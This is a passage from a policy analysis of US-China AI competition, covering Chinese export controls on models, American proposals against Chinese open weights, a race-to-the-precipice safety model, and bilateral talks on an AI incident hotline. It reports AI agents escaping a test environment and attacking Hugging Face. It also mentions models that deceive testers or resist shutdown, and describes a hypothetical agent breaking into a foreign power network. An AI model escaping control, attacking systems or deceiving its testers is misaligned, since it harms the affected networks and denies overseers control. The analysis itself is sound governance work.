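| Installs a lightweight version on users' devices | No licence needed |
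| Publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence available |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installs an unpublished model on a foreign customer's machines | Ordinary licence needed |

Publishing a model's weights would involve an easier procedure than installing an unpublished model for one foreign bank. That makes more sense if officials mainly want to stop foreign companies from acquiring technology that China has not chosen to share than if they mainly want to prevent misuse. A company that installs a model for one bank knows who the customer is and can limit by contract what the bank does with it, while a company that publishes the weights gives the model to everyone, including criminals.

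### The first registrations

On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. An English translation in ChinaTechNews says they obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", and its headline calls them "cleared". The Chinese text says only that they completed the registration formalities and completed open-sourcing and licensing for overseas use. The post does not name the models, and nothing in it suggests that officials tested them for dangerous abilities. Neither company had replied to Reuters' questions.

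ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models. The registrations therefore did not open a closed market either.

Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro is a better indication of how the system has worked so far. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 19 days after the announcement. At launch, only one model scored higher on one of Artificial Analysis's indexes, so K3.1 Pro would probably have met the top-ten condition. There is no public confirmation that Moonshot registered, but the new duty did not stop it from publishing.

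Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). There were no reports of a final catalogue by early December, so the conditions and exemptions could still change.

### Safety and advantage in the Chinese draft

The Commerce Ministry gives safety as one of its reasons. Its spokesperson warned that criminals and other hostile groups could use malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, and said that AI must stay under human control. The draft's entries on hacking fit that explanation, as does a proposed ban in its biomedical part on exporting methods for making pathogens more dangerous.

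Much of the rest is about economic and political advantage. The draft covers solar panel manufacturing and AI chip design, which have little to do with a model escaping human control. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said the catalogue needed regular updates to protect national security and keep core technologies from leaving China. Yuyuan Tantian said China's standards could give the country more influence over international rules.

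The case of Manus, a Chinese AI agent, helps explain the attention to ownership. Its makers moved their headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta agreed to buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. In April 2026 Chinese authorities ordered the parties to cancel the deal, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. 荣 sees the case as an important influence on the new controls. Requiring registration when a foreigner takes over a technology's owner would warn officials about similar sales before they were complete.

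The Commerce Ministry says the draft is not directed at any country. But the draft promises easier exports for joint work among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has 29 founding members. Membership brings a country closer to China but does not make it better at preventing misuse.

Companies also influenced the draft. The lawyers Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, who took part in the consultations, told Yuyuan Tantian that officials kept adjusting the technical limits as the industry developed and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. That may be why the draft is more lenient towards open releases than Chen's proposal, which would require a security assessment for frontier models.

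The draft could still become a safety measure. Once companies have to report each major release, officials will know in time to intervene. After a serious incident, they could tighten the conditions for an automatic licence. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply of models but is not doing so.

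### American rules for weights

In its last days in 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world. The framework exempted models with published weights. According to Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New US Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), officials judged that the economic and social benefits of advanced open models outweighed the threats.

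The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect, and Cheung and Wang found no replacement as of August 2026. The government has since applied export controls to particular closed models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the case of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But Chinese legal scholars note that American law treats uploading weights to a site such as Hugging Face as publication, so they expect the United States to find it hard to stop Chinese models from spreading this way.

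American export policy has been strictest towards the models that are easiest to control. This makes some sense, because a government can stop a transfer that has not happened but cannot recall a file that people around the world already have. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious one is the moment before publication, but only China has direct power over the publication of Chinese models.

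### American proposals against Chinese models

By July 2026 the debate in Washington had turned to where open models come from. Cheung and Wang describe proposals to ban open-weight models developed in particular countries and to require country-of-origin labels. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration also seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models in general.

On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. They regard the trend as a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026). Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. Their recommendations, which have no legal force, are to bar Chinese models from federal contract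 work and sensitive infrastructure and to build up American open models as an alternative.

The security argument for the first recommendation is strongest for power grids and government networks, where a hidden fault of the kind the chairmen fear would do the most damage. It is reasonable to be careful there even without proof that such faults exist. The argument is weaker for an ordinary business that runs the weights on its own machines, because its data does not have to go to China and its engineers can limit what the model can reach.

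A ban on using Chinese models would do much less to prevent misuse. A criminal planning a cyberattack would not obey it, and foreign users could still download the weights. Building up American open models would not prevent misuse either, because an attacker could use an American model as well as a Chinese one with the same abilities and safeguards. More American open models would mainly reduce dependence on a rival and help American companies win back developers who now start with Qwen or Kimi.

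American officials who want to prevent misuse have more power over hosting than over downloads, because most customers for a model as large as K3 depend on a cloud company to run it. The government could require these companies to screen for dangerous requests to any powerful open model, whatever its country of origin. A rule that only barred them from hosting Chinese models would deprive Moonshot of income but add no protection against misuse of a similar American model.

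## How belief in a safety gap affects the race

American politicians often argue against AI rules by pointing to China, and Chinese officials have dismissed American calls for caution as attempts to hold China back. Both arguments depend on beliefs about how careful the other country is or what it would do if it got ahead. Even a false belief of this kind can make AI more dangerous, because a developer that expects a careless rival to win has more reason to hurry.

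### Four beliefs

Many Americans believe restraint is useless because China will not slow down. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. He adds that many people who defend American strategy this way first tell him they are not experts on China. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson argued on 15 September 2026 that America would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium.

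Others believe that China must not win even if its developers are careful. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and hack foreign governments and companies. These objections concern what the party would do with an AI that worked as intended, so better safety testing in China would not resolve them. In June 2026 Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the contest, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office.

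Many Chinese specialists believe the opposite, that Beijing's control over companies makes China the more cautious side. However, China's filing test does not cover frontier risk.

Chinese state media and some Chinese researchers also describe American safety talk as a cover for containing China. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and tighter chip controls on China. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America wanted "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei expects to need China's cooperation eventually while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

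Opinion outside the state media is less hostile. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) finds that much of the Chinese technology and policy community doubts Amodei's motives or the feasibility of his plan but does not reject a slowdown outright. Some influential people in Chinese AI policy have privately expressed interest in one.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

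A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3 and *e* is 0.6. To overtake, the follower has to set its safety more than 0.3 below the leader's, so the most it can expect from winning is just under *s* − 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s* × (1 − 0.6), or 0.4*s*. The leader can therefore raise its safety until the two are equal:

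*s* − 0.3 = 0.4*s*, so *s* = 0.5

In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, the chance of disaster is 50%. A larger lead or less hostility would reduce it. If *e* fell to 0.3, the leader could take full precautions and still win.

### What distrust does in the model

Armstrong and colleagues assume that both teams judge each other's precautions correctly. The following illustration goes beyond their paper by dropping that assumption.

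Suppose the follower wrongly thinks that the leader's precautions work only half as well as they do, but judges its own correctly. Letting the leader win now looks half as attractive, worth 0.2*s* instead of 0.4*s*. The leader has to cut its precautions to stay ahead:

*s* = 0.3 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.375

The chance of disaster rises to 62.5%, although neither team's technology has changed. This result also assumes that the leader knows about the follower's distrust. If it doesn't, it will keep its safety level at 0.5, and the follower will overtake it with a safety level just under 0.2.

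The leader can make a similar mistake. If it thinks the follower will take no precautions, it can be sure of winning only by keeping its own safety at or below 0.3, the size of its lead.

| What the teams believe | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each judges the other correctly | Leader | 0.5 | 50% |
| Follower underrates the leader's precautions by half, and the leader knows it | Leader | 0.375 | 62.5% |
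| Leader wrongly expects the follower to take no precautions | Leader | 0.3 | 70% |
| Follower underrates the leader's precautions by half, and the leader doesn't know it | Follower | Just under 0.2 | Just over 80% |

If America is the leader, the third row shows the effect of an unfounded American belief that Chinese developers are reckless, and the second and fourth rows show the effects of Chinese doubts about American precautions. Those doubts can have a basis, since OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

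### How far to trust the model

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure *e* for a government. The model assumes one race with one winner, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that the teams can't make agreements.

If a follower that finishes a few months later can also cause a disaster, the leader's precautions protect the world less than the model implies. That supports worries about what China does. But it is a reason to improve safety in both countries, which America can't do by cutting its own precautions.

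The results also depend on what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With two teams, and with µ (the range of possible capabilities) and *e* both set at 0.6, the chance of disaster is 50% if no team knows any capabilities, about 67% if all capabilities are public, and 75% if each team knows only its own. Because of public benchmarks, today's developers are closest to the case where all capabilities are public, though companies also keep stronger models that outsiders cannot test.

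Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues (2020) reached different results in *To Regulate or Not*, which models teams that race over many rounds and copy strategies that do well. When teams can reach supremacy quickly, those that ignore safety tend to win. In a longer race, an unsafe team has more time to suffer a setback. Under some conditions, society then does better if teams take more risks, so a rule that helps in a short race can do harm in a long one.

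Precautions also may not always slow development. Some safety work, such as preventing reward hacking, improves the product. Amodei argues that safety can also help a company compete for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. After a few recruits did so, he writes, those companies nearly always became more interested in those practices. He has an obvious interest in saying this, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that job applicants can see.

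### Competitors in safety frameworks

Some companies have made their safeguards depend on what other developers do. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation to the American government.

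OpenAI's framework of April 2025 had a similar clause that applied if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that before lowering its own requirements, it would confirm that the risks had really changed and check that doing so would not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. It would also announce any reduction in its requirements.

A reasonable argument for these clauses is that if anyone can download a model that builds cyberattacks, one more company's refusal to help adds little protection. But a company that has one must judge its competitor's safeguards, and it has commercial reasons to judge them harshly. Anthropic's own finding that GLM-5.3 lacked meaningful safeguards is the kind that could trigger such a clause. The argument also applies only to abilities that the competitor's model has, so a weak Chinese model with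 no safeguards doesn't justify removing them from a much stronger American one.

Anthropic's weakened pledge to pause also depends on competitors. In February 2026, Time magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The company would now delay development only if it considered itself the leader of the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. This resembles the model's result, since the company commits to caution only when it has a lead. A company in second place would not be committed to delay, even if its AI system were just as dangerous.

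### The conditional calls for a slowdown

In the summer of 2026, people at the leading American companies began to ask for a way to slow down, nearly always on condition that others did too. Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June. On 28 July, employees of several developers published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,324 signatures a few days later by Willison's (2026) count. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

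The signatories acknowledged that no company could risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. As a partial exception, Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack on Hugging Face had forced his company to pause its model training. Nobody had made that pause conditional on China. But a company can justify stopping much more easily after an accident than before one.

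Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for acting now. AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and he fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
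3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones and to verify that they comply.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. That step makes promises easier to check but does not itself slow development. Development slows in the second and third steps, which depend on competitors and governments.

Amodei wrote that America's ability to slow down "will be limited by the lead" its companies have over authoritarian countries. In November he described a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also cited the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. China is therefore one of several reasons he gives for continuing, and he might reach the same conclusion without it.

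He did propose a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better versions of themselves. Anthropic has voluntarily taken some first steps towards these rules. So the belief that China must not win has limited how far Anthropic will go alone, but it has not ruled out all restraint.

### China as an argument against American rules

The clearest evidence that beliefs about China affect safety policy comes from an AI order that President Trump was due to sign on 21 May 2026. He called off the ceremony at the last moment, telling reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Twelve days later he signed a version that cut the period for voluntary government testing before release from 90 days to 30, according to *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026).

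The fear of losing ground to China delayed the order and may have deprived the testers of 60 days. It was not necessarily the only reason. The Star's *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep ‘lead’ over China* (2026) reports that Trump also disliked "certain aspects" of the order. Anthropic and other developers had commercial reasons to prefer a shorter wait, whatever China did.

Trump has also used the argument more broadly. He said that a patchwork of state rules would let China gain ground, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US*. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) recounts that in September he called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. Yet before his meeting with Xi Jinping that month, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same.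 His claims that China opposes a slowdown and that it would welcome American restraint are consistent only if China wants America alone to slow down.

Sheehan's main objection is that China regulated AI heavily and still caught up. Content tests delayed some Chinese models by several months at first, and some companies gave up on generative AI to work on industrial uses. But the best Chinese models still drew much closer to American ones. He credits this progress to China's researchers and engineering resources, and argues that policy matters far less than talent, capital and computing power.

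In the model's terms, that means capability matters much more than time saved on precautions, and Armstrong and colleagues found the least danger in that situation. A few weeks of testing would then be unlikely to decide who wins. China's experience is imperfect evidence for this because its tests check political answers and other content, and thorough tests for biological weapons or loss of control could take longer and cost more. It is still strong evidence against the claim that a country would lose the race if it imposed any serious requirement before release.

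### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Amodei wants tighter chip controls, and action against Chinese developers that train their models on the outputs of American models, so that America's lead is large enough for it to slow down safely. In the race model, a bigger lead lets the leader take more precautions, which supports the first part of his reasoning.

He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk, but the present American lead looks too short to allow that much delay. It is about three months by Raschka's measure. Even if unreleased American models make it longer, a year's delay would probably use it all up if Chinese developers kept up their pace.

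In *America First*, mtslive asks whether America could slow down by itself, given that the case for global coordination rests on the fear that China would otherwise overtake it. An American slowdown might slow Chinese laboratories too, if they rely heavily on American progress. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that they see themselves as fast followers, which leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and then use the solutions. The disputed claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable's answers would, if true, be further evidence of this reliance.

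Attempts to widen the lead can also increase hostility. Suppose that chip controls raise the lead in the earlier example from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raise *e* from 0.6 to 0.8. The leader's safety is then 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5, the same as before. The Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay suggests that hostility does increase in this way. Zhuang notes that the official replies were overwhelmingly about his comments on China, with little about slowing down. Chip controls may still be worth having for military reasons, but they improve safety less than the longer lead alone would suggest.

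In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and how China would react if America gained an overwhelming advantage.

A lead also helps only if someone uses it for safety. Amodei proposes using it to develop AI more slowly, whereas Trump cited it in May as a reason to avoid a testing requirement. A larger lead will not make an administration more careful if it treats any loss of time as unacceptable.

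In the model, the leader's safety depends on its distance from the team in second place, and Anthropic's closest competitors are usually American. A company one month ahead of a domestic competitor can't use a three-month lead over China to slow down unless that competitor slows down too. Amodei's second step is meant to solve this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself, and observes that Anthropic is currently winning and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown designed by the companies could protect the one in front. Competition inside America would also remain dangerous even if China stopped developing AI, so the focus on China can distract from a problem Congress has the power to address.

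### Whether talk of a race creates one

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race was under way, because it encourages haste and makes cooperation harder. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a more recent paper Ó hÉigeartaigh helped write, applies the argument to American companies.

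Transformer traces the American fear to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. According to Transformer, the idea of a race has since distorted debates about AI in both countries and crowded out useful policy.

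Talk cannot be the whole cause of the race. China did publish the plan, and companies in both countries would compete for customers and investors even if no politician mentioned a race. The argument is more convincing as an explanation of particular decisions, such as Trump's cancellation of the May ceremony. It also explains some of the difficulty of cooperating, because a Chinese official who hears China called the supervillain has little reason to treat an American safety proposal as sincere.

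In the model, wrongly believing in a race can raise the risk of disaster by more than any increase in the table. If China were not trying to build the kind of AI that America fears, and America had no other rivals, the leader could take full precautions without losing anything. But if the leader still believed in the race described above, it would set its safety at 0.5 and unnecessarily accept a 50% chance of disaster.

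Alvin Graylin, who has also reported on Chinese developers' attitudes to safety, thinks Americans are making this mistake. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he flatly rejects the claim that China would keep going and win if America slowed down. He may be right about the government's priorities, but Chinese companies have shown few signs that they would stop on their own. They have benefited from American companies going first, so it is hard to predict from their past conduct what they would do if they caught up.

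### Whether Chinese leaders have the same goal

American companies and many officials see the race as one to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as human experts. Sheehan told Thompson that Xi instead sees AI as a tool for many industries. China's main AI policy of recent years, "AI+", promotes its use in manufacturing, science and other fields. Still, Sheehan says Chinese leaders care about AI far more than about any other technology.

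Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reaches a similar view and attributes the different priorities to both the limits on Chinese companies and the government's choices. An older article in The Wire China went further and argued that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI, because most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close.

That claim has become harder to defend when applied to companies. A leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is committed to building AGI. Moonshot states the same goal. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Z.ai wants its next model to train itself fully, and gives the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in AI far beyond human ability. A developer with that outlook might see less to gain from winning, but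 also less danger in cutting precautions.

China and the United States may mean different things by AGI, and so may be building different things. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to develop slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine software that rapidly improves itself. She connects the difference to China's strength in robot manufacturing and its shortage of advanced chips. If she is right, a plentiful supply of chips could move Chinese developers closer to the American goal.

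The importance of reaching AGI first depends on what AGI would let a country do. American national security specialists speak of a "decisive strategic advantage", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that losing on AI would mean losing everything. Sheehan accepts that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, but he doubts that a powerful AI could neutralise the other side's nuclear weapons and says nuclear specialists find the idea hard to accept. Without such an advantage, coming second would be much less disastrous, so it would be less risky for either country to be more careful.

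China's leaders may be starting to take the American view of the technology more seriously. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication, although some readers take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. The article did not call for a slowdown. Chinese officials could read it as a reason to seek one with America, or to make sure that China controls such a system first.

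## What the two countries have agreed, and what limits cooperation

China and the United States have agreed in writing to talk about AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither has promised the other that it will test a model before release or hold one back.

### The record so far

| Date | Occasion | What the two sides agreed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials' talks in Geneva | To exchange views | Separate statements by each government |
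| November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Lima | That humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written American account |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | To start a government dialogue on AI | Chinese announcement, with no American equivalent by July |
| September 2026 | Xi's state visit to the United States | To hold an AI dialogue and create a channel for AI incidents | Written lists from both governments |
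| November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | That humans should take part in military decisions that use AI | An American official's spoken account |

Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) traces the Geneva talks to November 2023, when both governments agreed they were needed, and calls the results modest. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks mainly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the Americans wanted a specialised discussion of security risks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic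 Complexities*, however, describes the Americans as generalists too. They came from the White House and the State Department, neither of which tests models. The talks did not continue after the US administration changed in 2025.

As of July 2026, Asia Society still counted the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The statement covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon but not the information that decision is based on, so a president who decided personally could still act on a false warning from an AI system.

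More than two years passed between the Geneva talks and the next official dialogue. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds this gap remarkable given how fast the technology was moving. Chinese officials announced after the Beijing summit that the two governments would talk (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). Paul Triolo expected the September meeting to produce no more than agreement on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

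The September commitments are the firmest, because both governments wrote them down in nearly the same words. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the dialogue and the incident channel as item seven of eight in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The White House's version, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), calls the subject "super intelligence" and promises the next exchange "by" November, where the Chinese list has "in" November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

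In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes these arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid escalating by accident. She points out that they are not arms control because they include no enforcement or verification.

There is much less evidence from Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But in the same interview he spoke only of "major" military operations. Under the narrower version, a commander could let a drone choose its own targets in a small attack. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks contained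 the agreement. In its account, China said more generally that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). By late November neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Officials have held the new dialogue at least once, during a round of trade talks in the United States in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The November session had not yet taken place on November 17, and it is unclear whether officials held one separately from the leaders' meeting on November 19. There is no public record of anyone using the incident channel. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

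### Where the two countries already agree

The most systematic evidence on where the two countries agree comes from Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read each document line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method they discussed. Two of the researchers then independently judged how closely the countries agreed on each topic, and settled their differences by discussion.

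| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
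| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; liability; trial schemes |

The countries agreed more about what could go wrong than about what to do. For example, both worried that users know too little about AI systems, but their approaches to disclosing information had little in common. They also agreed most on the least contentious topics. Few people in either country would defend an unreliable product, so agreement on reliability is weak evidence that the two could agree on how to handle a model that helps with cyberattacks.

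Dangerous capabilities received a middling grade because the two sides often approached the same danger differently. Documents from both countries mentioned chemical and biological weapons. But CAICT, the Chinese think tank, tested models' answers about hazardous chemicals as a matter of content security, in the same category as gambling and pornography. In the American documents, the question was how much a model would add to what someone could already do with the internet. Self-replication and escape from human control came up in some Chinese documents but far more often in American ones.

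Policy has changed in both countries since this comparison was made. About 85% of the American passages came from the executive branch, many from President Biden's AI order, which Trump has since rescinded. Federal policy now concentrates on hacking, and the study left out state laws such as California's. China's standards committee has now written at length about models that deceive their testers or resist shutdown. Official Chinese documents may now go further than federal American ones on loss of control, the reverse of what Siddiqui and colleagues found.

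Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China Perspectives on Extreme AI Risks and Global Governance*, compiled public statements by technical and policy leaders. Experts in both countries worried about AI escaping human control and about an intelligence explosion. The concern was therefore not only American, but prominent people who speak out about extreme risks are not a representative sample of their profession, let alone their government.

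Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's 2023 AI summit, which mentions catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control, but China did not join the governments' statement at the Seoul summit six months later. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University lists cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI agents as shared dangers. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, where Sun works, has argued that neither country gains if small groups acquire biological abilities that once required a state laboratory.

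### How an incident notice would work

Shortly after the Geneva talks, Christian Ruhl's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024) proposed a hotline to prevent misunderstandings. For example, if AI agents from an American company broke out of a test and entered a Chinese power company's network, engineers in China would see an attack from American servers and might reasonably assume that Washington had ordered it. A prompt message over the hotline could prevent retaliation for an accident.

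#### What would trigger a notice

The American proposal covers incidents that threaten national security, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). Neither government has published a threshold for notification. If the test is damage in the other country, the power company incident would qualify, but the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents probably would not, because the victim was an American site. If loss of control is enough, that attack would qualify, and so might many smaller escapes that harmed nobody.

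Different safety priorities make it harder to agree on which AI incidents warrant a warning. Because China's first guidance on AI emergencies dealt mostly with harmful content, its officials might want a warning about a model that floods the internet with banned political material. American officials would not regard that as an AI incident.

#### Who would send it

If an AI system escaped its developer's control, the developer would usually know first, but no federal AI law requires it to tell the US government. Large developers must report serious incidents to California, so the state could learn of an accident before the Treasury, which leads the American side of the dialogue. In China, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the police share responsibility for cyber incidents, but Vice Premier He Lifeng, who met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in September, is responsible for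 trade negotiations.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel. Sun wants each country to name the departments responsible and decide in advance which incidents require notice.

#### What it would contain

According to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun sees the channel as a way to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. In the power company example, a useful first message would state when the agents escaped, which addresses they were using, that no official had ordered the intrusion, and what the developer was doing to stop it. It would also name someone who could answer technical questions. The sender could provide all of this without handing over a model or explaining how it works.

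The government receiving an alert would have to pass the details to the power company quickly and decide how much to trust them. EconoTimes found no public account of what either side must do after an alert.

#### Why either side might stay silent

Sending a notice means admitting to a rival that a company has lost control of a system, and may reveal what that system can do. The sender may also fear that the rival will publicise the failure or use it to find more victims. If the sending country's own spies are active in the affected network, its officials may prefer not to draw attention to it.

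A government is more likely to report an incident if the other side would probably discover it anyway. Suppose a misunderstanding would do 100 units of harm, and the chance of one is 10% if the government stays silent and 2% if it sends a notice. The notice then prevents (0.10 − 0.02) × 100, or 8, units of expected harm, and the government should send it if the embarrassment and lost secrets would do less harm than that. If the other side would probably never discover the incident, the chance of a misunderstanding without a notice might be only 3%. The notice would then prevent only 1 unit of expected harm, and silence would often look better.

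On these invented figures, the channel works best for accidents that the other country will notice anyway. It works badly when a model escapes inside a laboratory and leaves no trace abroad, although the other country's developers might learn the most from that case.

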